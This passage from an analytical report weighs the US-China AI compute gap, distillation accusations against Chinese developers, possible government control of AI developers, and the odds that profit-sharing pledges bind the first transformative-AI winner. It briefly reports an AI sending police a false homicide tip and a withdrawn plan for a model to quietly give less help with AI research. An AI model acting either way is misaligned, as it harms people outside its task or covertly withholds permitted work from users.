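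Reports of R1's low cost caused a fall in share prices and much confusion. Epoch AI estimated that the chip time cost about $5 million for V3 and another $1 million for the reasoning training. Heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reports that DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips at $294,000. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 147,000 chip-hours. V3 took about 2.66 million, so the $294,000 can't include the cost of training V3.

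These figures exclude failed experiments, staff, data collection and the cost of owning enough chips to do the research. According to TechSpot, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with the hedge fund behind it. V3's final training run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that total. Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs. The low figures are best read as the cost of one successful run by a company that already knew what to do.

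After R1, Chinese models improved quickly, but so did American ones. The scores below, in percent, come from CAISI's tests, published in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025).

| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
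| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5, a model three months older, on one mathematics competition and lost on every other test in the table. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had already put DeepSeek behind on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software and hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and about four months in early 2026. R1 therefore came close to the leader at a favourable moment, and no Chinese model has overtaken the leader since.

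### A tenfold gap in compute

Chinese developers have far less compute than the American leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

A developer's effective compute is the amount of compute it has multiplied by how efficiently it uses that compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must be ten times as efficient to match it. If both adopt the same improvement, the follower must still be ten times as efficient as the leader. Epoch AI identifies three ways for a follower to become more efficient: inventing better methods, copying known ones, or training on the leader's outputs. It asks whether each helps followers more than leaders.

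Not every uncommitted developer has this handicap. With nearly as much compute as OpenAI, Google could retake the lead without being unusually efficient.

### Inventing better methods

A small developer has reasons to be inventive because its resources are scarce. It can't afford waste, and a risky idea that fails costs less in a small training run than in a large one. DeepSeek, for example, invented a group-scoring method that was cheaper than the one it replaced, and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text.

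Epoch AI still expects the leaders to invent new methods faster. Google produced the transformer (the design behind modern language models), and OpenAI produced the first reasoning models. Researchers find good methods by running experiments, which take up most of the compute that AI companies buy. Some methods, including the transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The leaders can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still twofold after adjusting for prices in China.

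That last point is weaker than it looks. Companies with a lot of compute made the great inventions, but they may not have needed the compute to make them, as Epoch AI concedes.

A follower may find it harder to keep an invention secret than to make one. DeepSeek published both of its methods, so a rival with ten times the compute could apply them on ten times the scale. To stay ahead for long, a follower would have to make a very large advance and keep it secret, though a short lead would be enough if the invention took it straight to transformative AI. Invention is the only one of the three ways that could by itself put a follower in front.

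### Copying known methods

Methods spread through gossip, published papers and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes rivals need only learn that something can be done. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival within seven months. The team's program scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half as much compute. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic had needed only two weeks.

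Copying the leader can shorten a follower's lag but not remove it. A follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need time to train its own. If that took three months, a leader improving at the usual 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index would have gained another 3.5 points.

In theory, a developer that copies others should need fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final training runs. Epoch AI looked for evidence of this in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. Both spent most of their research compute on things other than final runs. MiniMax's share for final runs was high enough to fit the theory but Z.ai's wasn't, so the question remains open.

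Leading developers also copy those behind them. Prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, and they can read Chinese developers' published papers. Copying favours followers somewhat, since there is more to learn from the developer in front, but hardly by a factor of ten.

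### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower benefit from the compute the leader has already used. In the original technique, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't normally reveal enough of these probabilities to allow this, so outsiders train their own models on the text of the answers instead.

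DeepSeek demonstrated the effect by distilling R1 into several small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, which is less than a three-thousandth of the text that went into V3. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
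| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The model with 7 billion parameters scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH, a set of school competition problems, but 22 points lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The smallest model did little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A small student model evidently learns to solve a familiar kind of problem more easily than it acquires broad knowledge. None of the student models matched R1 on any of the three tests.

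The saving in compute therefore depends on what one measures. It was more than a hundredfold for MATH. For broad ability, Epoch AI guesses that it is severalfold, based on patchy evidence such as Olmo 3, an open model that beat its best open rivals of the same size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3's developers trained it, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

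Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because only a follower can learn from a rival's stronger model. It could help a follower overtake, but not on its own. A fourfold saving would cut a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold, and the follower would still need an invention of its own worth a factor of 2.5 rather than ten.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on Olmo 3, doubts that distillation strictly limits a model to its teacher's level. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), he recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, and thinks distillation from Opus was much of the reason. However, Anthropic owned both models and could use Opus however it liked. Lambert also points out that the best models now need a great deal of trial-and-error training, in which a model has to learn from its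 own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, so a developer that is behind still needs chips.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and DeepSeek for only 150,000, which Lambert thought would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of their training.

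Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in just 14 days, about 80 times DeepSeek's February total, so Lambert's dismissal of DeepSeek's activity is out of date. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, Alibaba's would total 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Some of the exchanges may not have become training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and it is unclear how many of the answers they then trained on.

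OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot at the end of September, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. A White House memo in April had already accused actors mostly based in China of copying American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September three security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and claimed that the firms had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

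China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless the next day. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry is right that the technique is common, though that doesn't answer the charge of fraud. The agencies' word "core" goes further than the published evidence. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, accepts that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one developer. Counts of exchanges show that Chinese companies value Claude's answers, but not how much worse their models would be without them. The White House memo itself said the copies don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according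 to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

One exception is ByteDance, which reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If its managers were right that the ban would slow its progress, distillation speeds up development, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

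Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three American firms had begun sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They have limited what they share because they aren't sure how much competition law lets rivals tell each other. Also in April, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions.

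Technical defences may matter sooner. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If that holds up and other developers manage the same, the coming year will be a fair test of how much Chinese progress depended on distillation. News reports partly blamed such safeguards for Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5, which is an early hint that Chinese progress depended on distillation a good deal.

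### What could change the compute gap

A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, estimated that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%. American export controls, which restrict sales of the best chips to China, are part of the reason. But the controls came in gradually, and SemiAnalysis attributes DeepSeek's large stock of chips to that delay. DeepSeek's R1 is therefore poor evidence that a developer can do without advanced chips.

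Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad through cloud companies. Smuggling is hard on a large scale. Lambert thinks it is far easier to get access to a "banned" American model than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips and set them up. Renting is easier, but it leaves developers exposed to new American rules, as Moonshot has found.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for those who can't buy chips, which suggests that it weakens the controls. Both are partly right, because distillation moves the work of writing training examples onto American machines, but the follower still has to train its model on its own machines.

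China may eventually make enough good chips itself. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because China is behind in chipmaking and will struggle to expand production quickly. It expected China's odds of catching up to improve after that, and it saw signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that the government wants to push harder.

Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. If a leader held back each model for six months, anyone hoping to learn from it would start six months later. But the leader would lose sales, and Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling access. Customers may resist smaller restrictions too. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models would quietly give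 less help with certain kinds of AI research, then withdrew the policy after researchers protested (Willison, 2026).

### Which way the gap is likely to move

There is a good case that the gap will widen for the next few years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while the controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. If a follower only doubled its compute each year while OpenAI kept tripling its own, a tenfold gap would grow to 15-fold after one year and 22.5-fold after two. AI that speeds up AI research would widen the gap further, because the developer with the most chips can run the most AI researchers. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai and has little reason to exaggerate the gap between American and Chinese AI, has said that it may already be widening.

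A new method could let a developer that is behind overtake. Reasoning training improved efficiency far more than most inventions do, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out that the next such breakthrough will come from a developer with little compute. A tenfold improvement would be extraordinary, but a follower that had already narrowed the gap by distillation wouldn't need one so large. It would also need to stay ahead only until it had built transformative AI. American developers copied o1 within months, so a follower that made its discovery years before it could build transformative AI would probably lose its lead.

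Home-made chips would take longer to help a follower, but the benefit would last longer. If a follower's compute grew fivefold a year while the leader's grew threefold, a tenfold gap would close in about four and a half years. The follower would then have more compute for experiments, and the arguments for expecting leaders to invent faster would apply to it instead.

The earlier estimates of a follower's chances of overtaking assumed that neither developer had a lasting advantage. Adding a steady trend to the lag can represent a compute gap that grows or shrinks. The table adds such a trend to a starting lag of six months and keeps the random variation used in the earlier estimates.

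| Trend in the lag | Chance the follower is ahead after 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by one month a year | 8% | 10% |
| No trend | 14% | 32% |
| Shrinks by one month a year | 24% | 62% |

If chip shortages made the lag grow for three years, and Chinese production then made it shrink for seven, the follower would have a 44% chance of being ahead after ten years.

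## Whether a government could end up in control

A government may end up controlling the first transformative AI by building it, taking over the leading developer, or directing that developer while its shareholders still own it. Neither the United States nor China is known to have promised to share the gains with people abroad, so a government that gained control would probably have made no such promise.

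### What would happen to a company's pledge

| Promise | The state builds the system | The state takes over the developer | The state directs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall contract | Does not bind the state | Pays only if the company still earns the profits | Still binds, but lower profits may owe little |
| Shares set aside for the public | Probably lose value | Receive compensation, or stay in place if the state buys only other people's shares | Keep their claim on whatever profit remains |
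| A founder's personal promise | Less wealth to give away | Could cover the compensation | Unchanged |

If a government took over a company by buying most of its shares, the company would still be bound by its contracts. But the government might run it at cost, leaving no profits to share under a Windfall Clause. If the government instead seized the models and data centres, the company would still be bound by its pledge but would have little left to pay with.

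In the United States, the government must pay for property it takes, normally at the market price on the day it takes it. Suppose it bought out all the owners of a company worth $1 trillion, and transformative AI then raised the company's value to $10 trillion. A foundation with 26% of the shares would have received $260 billion for a stake that would now be worth $2.6 trillion.

Government direction of a firm leaves the firm's pledge legally intact, but an order that limits sales could shrink the payment. In a $120 trillion world economy, a firm whose profit fell from $3 trillion to $1.2 trillion would owe $10.8 billion under the Windfall Clause instead of $371 billion, a drop of 97%. A 5% shareholder's claim on the profit would fall by only 60%, from $150 billion to $60 billion.

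### What governments are building

The best-known call for a state effort came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The name is a little misleading because the commission wanted to give long contracts to private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, whereas the government owned the wartime bomb factories.

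The nearest thing since then is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It aims to build the world's most powerful scientific platform, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). That averages about $18 million each. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported another $159 million of awards in October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects.

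Some of this may not be extra money for science, because Darío Gil's office is reportedly diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission, which he runs. Gil disputes those reports, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). He describes the mission's goal as an "Internet of Science".

The Genesis Mission focuses on science, but it could still produce transformative AI, because an AI that made decisive scientific discoveries could pass one of Karnofsky's tests. The mission depends on private technology, however. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If a Genesis project made the decisive discovery with one of these companies' models, the company would still own the model.

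China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 promotes the use of AI throughout the economy and calls for exceptional measures to make the country self-sufficient in chips and other core technologies. A state fund for the AI industry, set up in January 2025, had 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. The next month, Alibaba alone announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. Cheap loans and local subsidies would raise the state's total, but people outside the government can't easily add them up.

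The Chinese government's ties to developers matter more than its own projects. Funds owned by several Chinese cities invested in Z.ai in 2025. State-backed investors also hold 1% stakes, known as "golden shares", in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance. These stakes can carry a board seat or a veto. The state can therefore influence a developer without providing most of its funding.

The European Union announced in 2025 that it would raise €20 billion for a few very large AI computing centres. Swiss public universities trained an open model, Apertus, the same year, but it was far from the frontier. Gulf governments have more money, and some have bought shares in American companies. MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, has a stake in both OpenAI and xAI.

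All these programmes are small compared with private spending. The figures below cover different periods, so they show only the rough scale. The figure for OpenAI's funding round comes from Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

| Effort | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, commitments by July 2026 | Over $5 billion |
| China's AI industry fund, 2025 | $8 billion |
| EU computing centres, planned | €20 billion |
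| The whole Manhattan Project, in today's money | $35 billion |
| OpenAI's funding round of February 2026 | $110 billion |
| AI investment by the largest cloud companies in 2026 | Nearly $700 billion |

The cloud companies spend more than the Genesis Mission's $5 billion every three days, but the United States could afford far more. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, and the same share would now be roughly $125 billion. A state project would have more trouble finding researchers and chips than money, because private companies already have most of both.

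A secret government programme would not appear in public rankings, but it would be hard to fund without anyone noticing. At roughly $30,000 per H100, as many chips as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $52 billion. Congress gave the National Intelligence Program, which funds most American spying, $76.5 billion for 2024. A government that wanted to move quickly would do better to start from a private developer's model.

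### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to let the military use its Claude models without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Transformer, the government's threats included declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain and forcing it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence. These two threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would be calling Claude too risky to buy while treating it as essential.

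Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic in March under two different laws, and the courts have since disagreed about the two designations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company.

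In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic says the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to one, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample on which to base a prediction.

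Anthropic remained a leading AI developer after losing the Pentagon as a customer. The company says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, but it kept its restrictions, took the lead on Epoch AI's index in June and sold shares to the public in November.

The government also had another supplier, because xAI agreed during the dispute to let the military use Grok in classified systems. As long as several developers have models of similar quality, officials can switch suppliers and have little need to seize a developer. That would no longer be true if one developer were far ahead, so the Pentagon's restraint in 2026 is weak evidence of what it would do then.

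### The National Security Agency and cryptography

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, has intervened in research itself. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer of 2026 that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it.

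VandeHei says it is unclear whether all three companies paused, but two unnamed sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) say they did, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography to the government and restricted access to the findings (Anthropic, 2026). They would not publish their methods, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. But they did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating in a podcast broadcast the next day, saying the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

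The NSA is considering tighter rules. Geo News reports that people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and that the agency might see important findings first. It is unclear whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway.

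The pause covered one field of Anthropic's research. One source said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A pause of that length across all of Anthropic's research would have used up about two-thirds of a 90-day lead, but 90 days is at the short end of the estimates.

VandeHei also claims that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, and likens this to a secret regulatory regime. Such vetting could decide which company sells a powerful model first, and so which earns the most. It would not normally change which company builds one first, or cancel a pledge to share the profits.

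### What the law allows

American law gives the government more power to direct a developer than to take one over. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers. It is doubtful that this power extends to making a developer retrain a model without its safeguards, and no court has settled the question. Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict the sale of technology abroad. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the appeals court applied to Anthropic, lets agencies exclude a supplier.

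None of these gives the president a general power to seize a company. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952, 55 days after President Truman seized the steel mills, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A government that took over an AI developer illegally might still control it for about two months, which could matter a great deal if AI were improving very fast.

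With Congress's support, the government could go much further and take over an AI developer, as it took over the railways in the First World War. It paid the railways' owners a rent based on past earnings and returned the railways in 1920. Under a similar arrangement, the state would decide how to use the AI developer's technology, and shareholders, including any charities, would receive a fixed income but none of the windfall.

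Chinese law gives companies less protection from the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian property in return for compensation. A company would also have little hope of defeating the Chinese leadership in court, whereas Anthropic partly succeeded against the US government in a San Francisco court.

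China can also restrict what its developers send abroad. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. A similar rule for advanced AI models would not change who owns them, but it could keep a breakthrough inside China if its developer had not yet published it.

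### Sharing by law

A government could also make the winner share its gains by taxing it, without controlling it. Unlike a pledge, a tax applies to firms that promised nothing, and the state does not have to persuade anyone to agree to it before the winner is known.

The United States already taxes company profits at 21%. A company with $3 trillion in profit, all of it taxable there, would owe $630 billion, well above the $371 billion due under the Windfall Clause. But Congress would presumably spend most of that money on Americans.

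Several proposals would give the public shares as well. In April 2026 OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest on citizens' behalf so that they gained from AI's growth. By July it was in early talks with the Trump administration about giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a broader plan in which the other leading AI companies would also give up 5%. That plan would include Google, Meta and xAI, none of which is known to have set shares aside. Altman has in mind something like Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, though the plan would probably need approval from Congress (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

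Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June, a 50% levy on AI companies, paid in shares. Trump showed interest in the general idea the same month and promised that the public would "become very rich", according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. Trump's government has already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and other companies, so public ownership is more familiar in Washington than it used to be.

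If a company paid the levy by issuing new shares until the government held half, everyone else's percentage would halve. A 26% stake like the OpenAI Foundation's would shrink to 13%. The public would own far more in total, but less of the company would belong to an organization with a mission to benefit all of humanity.

A 5% stake would be modest by comparison. If five AI companies were worth $2 trillion each, the fund would hold $500 billion, or about $1,500 per American. Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per Norwegian, by Zuckerman's figures, so the AI fund would need to grow about 265-fold to match it per person. If the fund held 5% of the earlier firm, its share of the $3 trillion profit would be $150 billion a year, or about $440 for each American, and people in other countries would receive nothing.

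Economists on both the left and the right object that the United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to create a fund. This is a good argument against buying shares, but it is much weaker if companies give shares to the government, which would then need little money of its own.

Zuckerman's other worry, that a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition, is harder to answer. A government that owned part of today's leading AI companies would lose money if a newcomer overtook them. It might also hesitate to pass safety rules that reduced their value.

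Requiring sharing by law only partly avoids the problem of timing. Congress can wait until it knows who has won, but by then the winner may be rich enough to block a tax or able to avoid one by moving its profits. An American law would also have little effect on a Chinese winner.

### Whether a state would be in control at the decisive point

The history of nuclear technology is a reason to expect state control. Congress gave a government commission a monopoly over American fissile material in August 1946, less than a year after the end of World War II. If AI seemed as important as the bomb, private ownership of the leading system might seem just as unacceptable. Officials would probably have some warning, because developers already tell them about dangerous capabilities months before the public hears. Christiano's argument that a government would seize a firm on its way to economic dominance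 also fits the nuclear precedent.

A shrinking lead over China would add to the pressure. In July 2026, when new Chinese models seemed to have cut that lead to weeks, Washington was debating how tightly to control access to the best American models (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI did not begin as a government project. Officials who seized a developer would need its staff to stay, including foreigners who might not get security clearances. They would also need the computing power it uses, much of which belongs to other companies. Legal challenges could take longer than the race to transformative AI. The Anthropic case was still unresolved nine months after the blacklisting, while the median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted less than three months.

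Politics also makes a government takeover less likely for now. VandeHei and Allen report that Trump has no interest in new regulation and has approved a framework under which AI companies regulate themselves. But after Anthropic revealed that its AI had sent police a false tip about a homicide, the White House announced that reporting security incidents was "not optional".

The best argument against expecting a takeover is that a government can usually get what it wants without one. It can ask for a pause, delay a release, buy exclusive access or threaten a contract without having to run a laboratory or compensate shareholders. The events of 2026 fit this pattern. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, the state seems more likely than not to direct an American winner to some degree, while a takeover seems much less likely and a system built by the state itself least likely. Over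 ten years, a takeover would become more likely because Congress would have time to authorise public ownership.

State control would matter less for pledges in China, because no leading developer there is known to have made one. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so the danger to existing promises comes mostly from the US government. The companies could reduce that danger by promising the public a share of any compensation they receive in a takeover. The beneficiaries would then still get something, but only based on the company's price on the day the government stepped in.

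## The probability that a pledge binds the winner

The chance that a pledge will bind whoever builds transformative AI first is probably below 50%. If shares set aside for the public count as a pledge, plausible assumptions give 41% for a race that ends soon and 28% for a long one. If only a signed windfall contract counts, the chance is zero until a developer signs one.

### How to calculate it

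To find the coverage probability *C*, multiply each actor's chance of being first by the chance that a pledge binds it at that moment, then add up the results:

*C* = *p*₁*b*₁ + *p*₂*b*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*b*ₙ

The list has to include everyone who could be first, so the values of *p* add up to 1. Each *b* is the chance that a pledge binds the actor if that actor wins. For a company that has made a pledge, this is the chance that the pledge lasts until then. For a company that hasn't, it is the chance of making one in time and keeping it. If Google had a 20% chance of being first and a 10% chance of making a lasting pledge before then, it would add two percentage points to the probability that a pledge binds the winner.

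Whether pledges tend to fail together does not affect *C*, because only one actor can be first. The possibility of a law that cancelled both OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges would lower *C* no more than the possibility of two separate events, each as likely as the law and each cancelling one of the pledges.

### Who forecasters expect to be first

The most direct forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened on 7 August 2025, and an early reading from 61 people put Alphabet, Google's parent company, well ahead. By 2026, when it was listed beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, the question had 78 forecasters and more support for Anthropic. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level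 AGI?* had 60 traders in 2025.

The last column of the table shows the formula's results for these forecasts, assuming that only OpenAI and Anthropic have pledges and that each pledge has a 70% chance of lasting.

| Forecast | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early reading | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 28% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 34% |
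| Manifold, 2025 | 24% | 29% (with Microsoft) | 12% | 29% |

All three give OpenAI and Anthropic a combined chance of less than 50%. But the groups are small, and they are forecasting AGI, which may not arrive at the same time as transformative AI or come from the same developer. The Manifold market also depends on who reveals AGI publicly, so a developer that built it in secret would not count. If nobody has revealed it by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress. The favourite also differs between similar markets. The Information reported that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind in front.

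Which developer ranks first can depend on how a forecaster weighs the evidence. At the start of 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five developers on model quality, data, compute, talent and their use of AI in research. Google had the best average rank, 2.0, compared with 2.6 for Anthropic and 2.8 for OpenAI. FutureSearch still picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year because it considered talent and automated research most important. Doubling the weight of those two factors puts Anthropic first. Claude Fable 5.2 returned Anthropic to the top of Epoch AI's index in November 2026, which supports the pick, but the leader in 2026 may not be the first to develop transformative AI.

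There seems to be no good current forecast of which country will win. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* pays out if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so despite the title, its 60% doesn't indicate which will be first. It also had only three traders. Expert panels tend to forecast dates instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, covers when AGI will arrive and what might enable or block it.

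The nearest substitute is a survey of 67 experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), conducted a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. The experts estimated what share of "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, each country would produce ten years after the first one. The median answers were 40% for the United States and 30% for China. Of the 57 people who answered, 34 rated the United States higher and 15 rated China higher. The experts expected companies to produce 65% of digital minds and governments 15%. These are shares of later production, and a country could produce 30% of digital minds ten years on even if it had almost no chance of making the first. The survey is a reason not to put China's chance of being first near zero, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that chance.

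### A short race and a long one

Each contender's chance of being first, shown in the next table, is an assumption chosen to fit the evidence loosely. The short race ends within about two years. The long race lasts about ten, which gives Chinese developers more time to catch up and governments more time to step in. A state counts as the winner only if it builds the system itself or takes over the developer, in which case no company's pledge applies. The 70% chance that each pledge lasts until its maker wins is also an assumption.

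| Actor | Short race: chance of being first | Points a pledge adds | Long race: chance of being first | Points a pledge adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30% | 21.0 | 20% | 14.0 |
| Anthropic | 28% | 19.6 | 20% | 14.0 |
| **Coverage from these two** | | **40.6** | | **28.0** |
| Google | 20% | 14.0 | 15% | 10.5 |
| Other American firms | 8% | 5.6 | 5% | 3.5 |
| Chinese developers | 9% | 6.3 | 20% | 14.0 |
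| A state in control | 5% | 3.5 | 20% | 14.0 |

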